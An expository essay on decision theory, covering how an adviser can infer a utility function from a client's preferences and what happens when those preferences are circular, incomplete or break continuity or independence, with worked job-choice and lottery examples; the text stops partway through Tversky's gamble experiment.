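# Advising agents with incoherent preferences: inferring a utility function and finding reasons to act

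## Preferences, utility and advice: the terms and the puzzle

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices follow, or ought to follow, from what the agent believes and wants. The standard rule in its normative branch, which is concerned with advice and criticism, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how desirable the agent finds an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this is a minimal account of rationality, since it deals only with how the agent's desires cohere and leaves open whether they are good.

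Theorists usually infer an agent's utilities from their preferences, which works only if the preferences are coherent. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, pointed to experiments in which people's preferences were circular, and argued that utility theory could not represent, even roughly, what people prefer in many economic situations. This is a problem for an adviser who follows the standard rule, because such people may have no utility to maximise.

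### The client

Suppose a client has three job offers, A, B and C, and a current job, D, which she could keep. She cares about pay, about how interesting the work is, and about location. On each of these she has a perfectly orderly ranking:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C | D |
| Interest | B | C | A | D |
| Location | C | A | B | D |

She compares the jobs two at a time and prefers whichever is better on more attributes. A beats B on pay and location, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and location. So she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. All three offers beat D on every attribute, and she prefers each of them to D.

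The same pattern occurs in voting, where it is called Condorcet's paradox. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, imagines three friends with the three rankings in the table choosing a snack for the group. Although each friend's ranking is consistent, the majority's preferences form a circle. He then applies the paradox to a single agent, replacing the voters with dimensions of value. Butler and Blavatskyy (2020), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, do something similar for a person comparing risky options by their attributes. May had already argued that preferences based on many criteria could be expected to produce circles.

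The client's method may be to blame, because counting attributes ignores margins. If A paid ten times as much as C, C would still win by two attributes to one. Muñoz thinks majority counting is an implausible way to combine values for this reason, and uses it only as an illustration. If the client had scored every job on every attribute and ranked the jobs by their total scores, her preferences could not have formed a circle, because numbers can always be ordered from highest to lowest. But adding the scores requires a common unit for salary, interest and location, which she may not have.

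Preferences can also form a circle without majority counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes an example of Schumm's about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Whichever two boxes the buyer compares, she finds two of the colours equally attractive and lets the third decide. Red favours box 1 over box 2, green favours box 2 over box 3, and blue favours box 3 over box 1. Unlike in the client's case, the ranking on each single attribute is already slightly disorderly, because the buyer likes the red ball in box 1 more than the one in box 2, yet finds the one in box 3 level with both. The entry also cites a more general result from 1986, in which Steedman and Krause showed that no rule for building an overall ranking out of rankings by attribute can meet four reasonable-looking conditions and also guarantee an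 orderly result. A critic can therefore fault the client's rule without having a fully satisfactory one to offer her.

### The vocabulary of preference

Most philosophers take a preference to be a comparative judgement, so the client prefers A to B if she considers A more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists count a person as preferring whatever she chooses. The difference will matter when an adviser has only behaviour to work from, but the formal definitions are the same on both readings.

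The client *strictly prefers* one job to another if she ranks it higher. She *weakly prefers* it if she ranks it higher or the same. She is *indifferent* between two jobs if she weakly prefers each to the other, as she might be if a second firm made her an offer identical to A. Theorists generally start from weak preference and define the other two in terms of it. For example, she strictly prefers A to B if she weakly prefers A to B but does not weakly prefer B to A.

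Preferences are *complete* if, for every two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The client's preferences are complete because she has a verdict on each of the six pairs of jobs. A standard example of someone who may lack a verdict is Sartre's student, torn between looking after his mother and joining the French Resistance. On one common reading, he has no ranking of the two options at all, which is different from being indifferent between them. Gaps like this can be harmless. If the client knew that she preferred A to every other job, she could accept A without comparing B and C. Most decision theorists therefore require only that a person *could* fill the gaps without breaking any other condition of rationality. Preferences that merely have gaps are incomplete, and the word "incoherent" is best kept for preferences that break a consistency axiom, such as transitivity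 or the independence axiom for gambles.

Preferences are *transitive* if whoever weakly prefers x to y, and y to z, also weakly prefers x to z. The client's preferences are not transitive. She prefers A to B and B to C, so transitivity requires her to rank A at least level with C, but she ranks C above A. Filling gaps in her preferences cannot help, because there are none. Some philosophers who regard transitivity as a condition of rationality defend it by appealing to money pumps, in which a series of trades, each in line with the agent's preferences, leaves her with something worse than she could have kept for free. Davidson instead compared "preferred to" with "longer than", and held that neither phrase keeps its meaning if the relation is not transitive.

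A preference *cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its starting option and contains at least one strict step. For example, a drinker might be offered 1,000 cups of coffee, the first unsweetened and each of the others with one more grain of sugar than the last. If she cannot taste a single grain, she may be indifferent between every cup and its neighbour, yet prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. Her cycle then has 999 steps of indifference and one strict step. The client's cycle has three steps, all strict. D lies outside it, because she does not prefer D to any other option and no chain of her preferences leads from D back to the offers.

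### From preferences to numbers

An *ordinal utility function* assigns a number to each option so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent strictly prefers it, and the same number when she is indifferent. If the client had only A, B and D to consider, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent her preferences, and so would 900, 7 and 0, because only their order matters.

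With C back on the table the assignment breaks down. A's number would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed C's, and C's would have to exceed A's, so that A's number would exceed itself. This is an instance of a general fact. For any finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists just in case the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. (The proof is an elementary representation theorem, a type of result that links axioms on preference to the existence of a utility function.)

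Ordinal numbers suffice while the agent knows what each act will bring. Under uncertainty she needs more, as a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes clear. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. Two acts are open to her, and two states of the world, rain and no rain, are outside her control. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has 10. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

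| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take the umbrella. But if her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same and the numbers change to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The advice is therefore meaningful only if the distances between the numbers, as well as their order, correspond to something about the walker.

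Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, used preferences over gambles to measure the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between options. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not. This method assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, and that assumption needs support from further axioms about gambles.

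The procedure cannot set up its first lottery for A, B and C, because it needs a best prize and a worst prize, and the client's three offers include neither.

### What the advice could mean

If utility only measures preference, telling someone "This act maximises your utility" means only that she prefers no other available act to it. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that, on this view, a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms maximises expected utility just by acting on the preferences she already has, and that a person whose preferences violate them has no utility function whose expectation she could maximise.

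The client is in the second position as regards A, B and C. She prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. Her adviser therefore can't avoid the problem by dropping the word "utility" and telling her to take the job to which she prefers no other, because none of the three is such a job. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make the general point that a set of three options in a cycle contains no best one, since another option dominates each. The *Preferences* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more bluntly that such a preference "does not guide choice at all".

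Indifference also fails to single out an option, and nobody thinks it a defect. If someone is indifferent among three jobs, an adviser can truthfully tell her that each of them maximises her utility, and she can toss a coin. But the adviser would have to tell the client with incoherent preferences that none of the options maximises utility.

Some theorists respond by reading "maximise expected utility" as an instruction to *have* preferences that some utility function fits, so the client is at fault for not having them. Thoma notes that this turns the theory into one about coherent ends, where it had looked like a theory about the means to them. The client may need to hear this instruction, but it does not answer her question, which was which job to take. If utility is instead something in its own right, such as the strength of her desires, and preferences are only evidence of it, then one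 offer might maximise her expected utility even though her preferences are circular.

### Three questions

Three questions about a person like the client are easy to confuse: whether a utility function exists for her, whether an adviser can find it, and whether she has reasons to act if there is none.

Proof can partly settle whether she has a utility function, since it shows that no ordinal utility function fits the preferences she has stated. It is still open whether those preferences are the right thing to fit. She may have misdescribed the options or misreported her views. The answer also depends on an older dispute about utility between formalism, on which having a utility function is just having preferences that fit one, and realism, on which utility is a psychological quantity.

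Finding a utility function is a separate task from establishing that one exists, and it can fail even when one clearly does. A client's considered preferences might be perfectly coherent, but the adviser may see only a few of her choices, some of them careless. The adviser can also make the reverse error, calculating numbers that match most of what the client says but don't represent anything she wants.

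The client can give reasons for taking a job without consulting any ranking. For example, A pays better than B, and C is in the place she would most like to live. These seem to count in favour of taking a job whether or not her preferences fit a utility function. But some philosophers hold that all of an agent's reasons depend on her desires or ends, and they need to explain what happens to those reasons when her preferences conflict.

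A *reason to act* is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, as A's salary counts in favour of taking A, though other considerations can outweigh it. A *requirement of coherence* is a demand that attitudes fit together. The client violates one by holding her three preferences at once, and she could meet it by revising any one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the contrast with a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he has good reason to hold, but they can agree that he should not hold both.

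Whether anyone has a reason to comply with such requirements is a separate question. Broome formulates one possible answer, which he calls "medium normativity": if rationality requires something of a person, that fact is itself a reason for her to do it, though perhaps one that morality or prudence can outweigh.

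## Testing whether preferences fit a utility function

An adviser can test someone's preferences by asking about the options two at a time. If the person can compare every pair, as the client can, the adviser can then check each group of three options for transitivity. Four jobs make four such groups, and the client's preferences violate transitivity only among A, B and C.

### Options with certain outcomes

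We can use a simple score to prove that preferences over a finite set of options have an ordinal utility function if and only if they pass this test. An option's score is the number of options, including itself, to which the person weakly prefers it. If Ruth, another of the adviser's clients, ranks the same four jobs A, B, C, D from best to worst, then A scores 4, B 3, C 2 and D 1.

Such scores always match the preferences. If the person weakly prefers x to y, then by transitivity she also weakly prefers x to everything to which she weakly prefers y, so x scores at least as high as y. If her preference for x is strict, x scores higher, because x gets a point for itself and y does not get that point. If she is indifferent, each option scores at least as high as the other, so the scores are equal. Since her preferences are complete, strict preference and indifference are the only possibilities.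 Conversely, any preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

No utility function fits the client's cycle, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. A cycle with only one strict preference fails for the same reason. The coffee drinker's 1,000 options would all need equal utilities, but the first would also need a higher utility than the last.

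The scoring method still produces numbers for the client. A, B and C each get 3 points: one for the offer itself, one for the offer it beats among the other two, and one for D. D gets 1 point. Equal scores for A, B and C wrongly imply that the client is indifferent among them. An adviser who calculates utilities therefore has to check them against the preferences they came from.

Bradley (2014) explains in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* that the result still holds for an infinite set of options if they can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but it can fail for larger sets. Suppose someone cares first about the length of her commute and looks at pay only to break ties, and both can vary continuously. Her preferences are complete and transitive. But for each length of commute, a utility function would need a separate stretch of the number line for the different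 levels of pay. Each stretch would contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, and there are more possible lengths of commute than fractions, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

### Gambles with known probabilities

An ordinal function is of little use to Ruth if she has to choose between a firm offer and the chance of a better one. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries have an *expected* utility function. A lottery here is a list of prizes with their probabilities, and a prize can itself be a lottery. Their axioms, in slightly modernised form, are these:

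- *Completeness* and *transitivity* hold for lotteries as well as for sure outcomes.
- *Continuity*: if someone weakly prefers x to y and y to z, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between y and a lottery that gives x with probability p and z otherwise.
- *Independence*: she weakly prefers x to y just in case, for any z and any p above zero, she weakly prefers a lottery giving x with probability p and z otherwise to one giving y with probability p and z otherwise.

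The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the prizes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that any other function that represents her preferences in this way equals a × u + b for some positive number a and some number b. The proof also assumes that she cares only about the overall chances of the prizes, so she is indifferent between a lottery that contains another lottery and a single lottery with the same overall chances.

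The adviser can build Ruth's utility function with the method used to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. He sets the utility of her best option, A, at 1 and her worst, D, at 0. He then asks whether she would rather have B for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D. She takes the gamble. When the chance of A is 60%, she takes B. He tries chances between 60% and 90% until she has no preference, which happens at 80%, so u(B) = 0.8. He asks the same questions about C and she has no preference at 50%, so u(C) = 0.5.

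Now suppose Ruth has been offered B and must accept it today or let it go. If she lets it go, she thinks she has a 60% chance of getting A, a 30% chance of getting C and a 10% chance of being left with D. The expected utility of waiting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75. B has a utility of 0.8, so she should accept it.

The same example shows why the theorem is true. Ruth is indifferent between C and an even chance of A or D, so by independence the adviser can replace C with that gamble without making waiting better or worse for her. Waiting then gives her a 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 75% chance of A, with D otherwise. He knows that B is as good to her as an 80% chance of A, and by independence she prefers a higher chance of A to a lower one, so she prefers B to waiting. For someone who satisfies the axioms, the expected utility of any lottery is the chance of the best prize, with the worst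 prize otherwise, that she considers equally good. Continuity ensures that such a chance exists.

Changing the scale does not change the advice. If D is set to 10 and A to 60, then B is 50 and C is 35. Waiting has an expected utility of 47.5, still below B's.

### Two questions, two numbers

Once the adviser has these numbers, he can predict Ruth's answers to questions he has not asked. If job B is worth 0.8 and job C is worth 0.5, she should be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If she says she would need an 80% chance of A to be indifferent, her answer implies that B is worth 0.9, which conflicts with the earlier value of 0.8.

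This happens regularly in practice. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) asked 65 economics students at the University of Murcia to value two states of chronic ill health. In the milder state, a person has some problems with walking and self-care, moderate pain and moderate anxiety or depression. The students answered each type of question in a separate session, at least a week apart. In one session, they compared 13 years in the milder state with a gamble between 13 years in full health and death, and the researchers adjusted the odds until each student was indifferent. The median student was indifferent at a 58% chance of full health. If death has a utility of 0 and 13 healthy years have a utility of 1, then 13 years in the milder state have a utility of 0.58.

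In another session, the researchers set the gamble at the odds each student had already given and asked how many years in the poorer health state would be exactly as good. A consistent student would say 13, but the median answer was 17. If every year counts equally, the median figures now give that state a utility of 0.58 × 13/17, or about 0.44.

A gap of this size can change the advice. Suppose a patient with 13 years to live in this state could have an operation that has a 50% chance of restoring full health and otherwise kills them. They should refuse it if the utility of their current state is 0.58 and accept it if the utility is 0.44. Bleichrodt and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the method.

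The inconsistency is a problem for more than expected utility. If someone is indifferent between the gamble and 13 years, and also between the gamble and 17 years, then by transitivity she must be indifferent between 13 years and 17. But the analysis included only students who preferred more years to fewer. Some of them may have changed their minds between sessions or answered carelessly, but random slips alone would not explain why the answers moved so strongly in one direction. Everyone was asked the questions in the same order, which may have contributed. Hershey and Schoemaker had found a similar discrepancy in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985), where they varied which question came first and tested gains and losses separately. Questions answered with a probability led to systematically higher utilities than questions answered with a sure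 amount.

The students' answers were more consistent when both sides of the comparison were gambles. In one question, the researchers asked what chance of full health would be as good as a 35% chance of 13 years in the poorer state, with death otherwise. The median answer, 16%, puts the utility of the state at 0.16/0.35, or about 0.46. A companion question, answered in years, gave almost the same figure. But this agreement depends on counting every year equally. When Bleichrodt and colleagues allowed later years to count for less, as their fitted model suggested they did, the two methods gave different figures.

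### Deriving probabilities from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, but nobody can tell Ruth the exact chance that a young firm will survive. Savage's 1954 theorem derives both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. It assumes that she ranks *acts*, each with a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. Suppose the adviser lets her choose between a bet that pays $500 if firm A survives for two years and one that pays $500 if firm C wins a certain contract. If she prefers the first bet, she must think that A's survival is more likely than C's winning the contract.

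Some of Savage's six axioms rule out other explanations of her choice, so that such bets reveal her beliefs. The size of the prize must not affect which event she would rather bet on, and an outcome must be equally good in every state. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, is much like independence. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, her preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Savage also needed events of arbitrarily small probability to turn comparisons of likelihood into numbers, and one can obtain these by imagining a long enough series of coin tosses. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function unique up to positive linear transformation.

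These results are strong, but they require preferences over some very strange acts, because for every outcome there must be an act that produces it in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility, following an objection by Luce and Suppes, gives the example of an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Ruth would likewise have to rank an act that gives her a happy career at firm A even in states where firm A has closed.

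Bolker and Jeffrey avoided this by using only one kind of object. In their theory, acts, outcomes and states are all propositions, and a person can have both a degree of belief in a proposition and a view of how desirable its truth would be. For Ruth, the desirability of "I take job A" is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities if she takes the job. The calculation therefore allows for the possibility that her joining the firm would make it more likely to survive. Savage's principle, by contrast, is plausible only if the states do not depend on the act.

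The main axiom on preference, *averaging*, says that if two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true is neither better than both nor worse than both. A second axiom, *impartiality*, tests whether someone finds two propositions equally probable. Jeffrey defended impartiality by saying that "the axiom is there because we need it", as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* reports.

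A drawback is that more than one pair of probability and desirability functions can fit the same preferences. Suppose that firm A will either prosper or fold. One pair gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 for prospering and −1 for folding. Another gives prospering a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 1, and folding a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −3. The average is 0 in both cases. If the probabilities and desirabilities of all other propositions are adjusted by the same formula, called a fractional linear transformation, the second pair yields exactly the same preferences as the first. The adviser then cannot tell from Ruth's preferences whether she thinks the odds are even, or is optimistic about the firm but would be three times as upset if it folded. Joyce showed that the theory can provide a unique probability function if it also takes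 account of her judgments about which propositions are more likely than others, separately from her preferences.

| Theorem | What the person ranks | Source of the probabilities | Which functions fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A finite set of options | None needed | Any that keep the same order |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries | Given in advance | u, or a × u + b with a positive |
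| Savage | Acts | Her preferences, which fix them uniquely | u, or a × u + b with a positive |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Propositions | Her preferences, which do not fix them uniquely | Fractional linear transformations of probability and desirability together |

### Structure axioms and coherence axioms

Every theorem about expected utility in this table assumes that the person has a complete ranking of infinitely many things. No client has such a ranking, so an adviser needs to know which axiom failures matter. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, follows Joyce in separating the axioms into two groups. *Structure axioms* require an infinite domain of a certain kind and a complete ranking of everything in it. *Coherence axioms*, such as transitivity and independence, require the preferences a person does have to fit together.

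If someone's preferences track the expected value of some function, they must satisfy the coherence axioms, because weighted averages of numbers do. But they need not satisfy the structure axioms. Ruth, for example, could have only a dozen preferences, all of which agree with a single utility function. So if her preferences violate transitivity or independence, no expected utility function fits them, whereas a gap in her ranking means only that the theorem cannot be used to prove that a unique function fits.

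Wedgwood doubts that rationality could require anyone to satisfy the structure axioms. To have a preference, a person must represent both things being compared. This takes some minimum of mental effort, and people have only a finite amount. If "ought" implies "can", then nobody is rationally required to have the infinitely many preferences that the axioms call for. He adds Joyce's point that some goods may be impossible to rank on a common scale, in which case a person who recognises this could reasonably have no preference between them.

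The usual reply is to require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences coherently, a condition theorists call *coherent extendibility*. With a finite list of answers, an adviser can check this by treating each answer as a constraint on the unknown utilities. Suppose Ruth ranks four jobs A, B, C, D from best to worst and has answered only two questions about gambles. She prefers B to an even chance of A or D, and prefers a 90% chance of A, with D otherwise, to B. If u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0, then u(B) must lie between 0.5 and 0.9, and u(C) must lie between 0 and u(B). Many functions satisfy these constraints. If she also preferred C to a 95% chance of A, with D otherwise, u(C) would have to be above 0.95. Because she ranks B above C, u(B) would have to be above 0.95 too, but her earlier answer puts it below 0.9, so no function would fit.

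Asking more questions narrows the range, but in general it isn't guaranteed to lead to the right function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that even where a person's utility function is unique, a sequence of functions can fit larger and larger sets of her choices and still converge to a function that doesn't represent her preferences. They prove that recovery is possible for a broad class of theories if the options are sums of money that depend on the state of the world and the person always prefers an option that pays more in every state. Salaries can meet these conditions, but it is less clear what would replace money when the adviser asks how interesting a job is.

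### When transitivity or completeness fails

A cycle rules out both an ordinal and an expected utility function. Adding options leaves the cycle in place, but removing one can break it. If any of the three offers fell through, the client's remaining preferences would pass the test, and the top-ranked offer would depend on which one fell through.

Someone who has no preference between a career in the army and one as a priest may be indifferent between them, or he may have a gap in his preferences, meaning that he cannot rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility describes a test for telling these apart, called "sweetening", in which the army salary is raised a little. If he had been exactly indifferent, he would now prefer the army. If he prefers the higher salary to the lower one but still has no preference between the army and the priesthood, he has a gap.

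A single function can match the one preference he has stated, for example by giving the army 2, the better-paid army post 3 and the priesthood 1. But this function also ranks both army posts above the priesthood, and he does not. To describe him accurately, the adviser needs a *set* of functions, including some that rank the priesthood highest, such as one that gives the army 1, the better-paid post 2 and the priesthood 3. He prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set ranks it higher. Every function ranks the better-paid army post above the ordinary one, but they rank the priesthood differently. Aumann introduced this approach to incomplete preferences over lotteries in 1962, and Bradley describes how to build the set for options with certain outcomes, using one function for each way of completing the ranking.

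Such a set contains every coherent way of filling the gaps, so for the client it would be empty.

An adviser who sees only choices could mistake incomplete preferences for intransitive ones. The man has to take some job, and if he picks the army one day and the priesthood the next, an observer might record him as indifferent between them. The record would also show him as indifferent between the priesthood and the better-paid army post, but as strictly preferring the better-paid army post to the ordinary one. These recorded preferences violate transitivity, although the man's actual preferences are only incomplete.

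### When continuity fails

Suppose a father whose child needs expensive treatment prefers job A to job B, and prefers either to losing his health insurance. He would give up A for B if A carried any risk of the loss. Let his utility u be 0 for losing the insurance and 1 for job A. Because he prefers B to every gamble between A and the loss, u(B) must be greater than every number below 1, so it must be at least 1. But he also prefers A to B, which requires u(B) to be less than 1, so no number can serve as u(B).

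His preferences may still be complete and transitive, and the adviser can represent them with two numbers for each option. The first is the probability of losing the insurance, and he prefers the option with the lower probability. The second is an ordinary expected utility, which matters only when those probabilities are equal. Theorists call this a lexicographic ranking because it works like alphabetical order. Some use infinitely large or infinitely small utilities instead.

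The adviser may doubt that the father wants to live by this ranking, under which no salary could make up for a one-in-a-billion greater risk to his insurance. The *Decision Theory* entry makes a similar point about death. Many people say they would never risk death to gain $10, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Stefánsson has objected on related grounds to using lexicographic utilities in public health, where the harm to be avoided comes in degrees and a trivial difference in it could decide a policy. Defenders of lexicographic utilities have replied to him, and the approach may suit people who have little information or time to calculate.

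### When independence fails

The best-known violations of independence come from a pair of choices that Allais devised in the 1950s. In one version, the chooser will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

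Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they would rather have $2,400 for certain than run even a small risk of getting nothing. They also prefer L3 to L4, since they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But L1 and L2 have the same prize on tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. If we ignore those tickets, as independence requires, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4.

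No expected utility function can fit both preferences. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $2,500 has utility 1, and $2,400 has utility v. Someone who prefers L2 to L1 must have v > 0.33 + 0.66v, which simplifies to 0.34v > 0.33. Someone who prefers L3 to L4 must have 0.33 > 0.34v.

The chooser still has a ranking. Presumably she prefers L1 to L3, which differs from it only in paying nothing on 66 of the tickets, so her order is L2, L1, L3, L4, which the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 can represent. But her adviser can no longer work out her view of a new gamble from its prizes and probabilities, as he did when Ruth was deciding whether to wait. He would have to ask her about each gamble separately or find another rule that fits her.

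Buchak has proposed such a rule, which lets a person give the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose the chooser values every dollar equally and gives a probability p of doing better a weight of p^1.2. To value L1, she starts with its worst prize, $0, then adds $2,400 times the weight of 0.99, her chance of getting at least that much, and $100 times the weight of 0.33, her chance of getting the extra $100. The total is about $2,398, just under the certain $2,400 of L2. By the same method, L3 is worth about $661 and L4 about $658, so the rule reproduces both common preferences, L2 over L1 and L3 over L4. Buchak's theory has its own representation theorem, with a weaker condition in place of the sure-thing principle, so an adviser can still have a utility function for someone who violates independence. But advising her to maximise its expectation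 would be wrong by her own preferences.

Another response is that the choices do not violate independence, because getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than getting nothing when no sure amount was offered. Whether an adviser should accept this description of the outcomes depends on when two outcomes count as different.

The problem may arise more often with some gambles than with others. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility described people's choices well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants. The Murcia students were also most inconsistent when one side of the comparison was a sure thing. Bleichrodt and colleagues got the best fit from prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly and mind losses more than they value equal gains, but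 Andreoni and Sprenger rejected that pattern of weighting in their data and thought a direct preference for certainty was the simplest explanation. Either explanation gives an adviser who wants consistent utilities some reason to ask Ruth to compare one gamble with another, and to be wary of numbers based on comparisons with a sure thing.

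## Telling real incoherence from apparent incoherence

The client says she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Before her adviser concludes that no utility function fits her, he should check whether she would give the same answers again, whether she holds all three preferences at once, whether "C" means the same thing to her in both comparisons, and whether each answer expresses a preference. Knowing how genuine cycles arise makes this easier, because a cycle with a recognisable cause is harder to attribute to chance.

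### How genuine cycles arise

Many cycles come from comparing options one attribute at a time. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, analysed people who weight the difference between two options on each attribute, giving larger differences more weight, and then add up the weights on each side. Suppose someone does this with jobs that she has scored from 0 to 10 on pay, interest and location. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, her preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if the weight of a difference is exactly proportional to its size. If a four-point lead in pay counts for more than twice as much as a two-point lead, some set of jobs will give her a cycle. The client is an extreme case, because she gives every lead the same weight.

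People who ignore small differences can also end up with cycles. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar prefers one cup to another only if the difference in sweetness exceeds a threshold. Preferences like hers form a *semiorder*. She can be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first to the last. Her strict preferences are transitive, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a larger one. An adviser can describe her preferences with a score for each cup and a threshold, and can still tell her that no cup is better than the unsweetened one.

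A threshold can make preferences cyclic when another attribute settles the close cases. In an example of Tversky's, an employer cares mainly about applicants' intelligence. Because IQ tests are imprecise, she ignores differences of, say, three points or less and goes by experience instead. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben 123 and four years, and Cal 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal for their experience, but Cal to Ann for his IQ. Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. It also fits the self-torturer, who in a well-known puzzle keeps accepting imperceptible increases in pain for money. Another of Tversky's examples is a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, each for a sum that seems negligible beside the price of a car. At $2,593 he realises that he would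 rather have the basic model than pay $504 for the extras.

Regret can produce a cycle even when money is all that matters. Suppose an employee can choose between bonus schemes that depend on the company's exports, and that she thinks the three possibilities equally likely:

| | Exports rise | Exports stay level | Exports fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme X | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Scheme Y | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
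| Scheme Z | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The schemes offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. But in regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, a person also cares about what she would have received from the option she turned down, and large regrets count for disproportionately more than small ones. If the employee takes Y over X, she will miss out on $20,000 if exports fall. If she takes X over Y, she will miss out on $10,000 in either of the other cases. Since one large regret weighs more with her than two of half the size, she prefers X to Y. For the same reason she prefers Y to Z, and Z to X. (If she simply counted the cases in which each scheme paid more, as the client counts attributes, her cycle would run the other way.)

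### Slips

The adviser can estimate how often people slip by asking them the same question twice. If someone answers wrongly with probability e each time, her two answers will differ when she slips exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, give the example of a question on which 32% of people reverse their answers. Its error rate is 20%, since 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

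Errors that common would create a lot of false cycles. Suppose Ruth ranks A above B and B above C, but has a one-in-five chance of getting each question wrong. Her answers will form a cycle if the comparison of A with C is the only one she gets wrong or the only one she gets right. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or about one in six. But the chance that she will give the same circular answers twice in a row is under 2%, so the adviser can learn a good deal about whether a cycle is real by asking the questions once more.

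Tversky relied on much more repetition than this. In his best-known experiment, people chose between gambles that each offered one prize and otherwise paid nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, and the better chance when comparing a with e.

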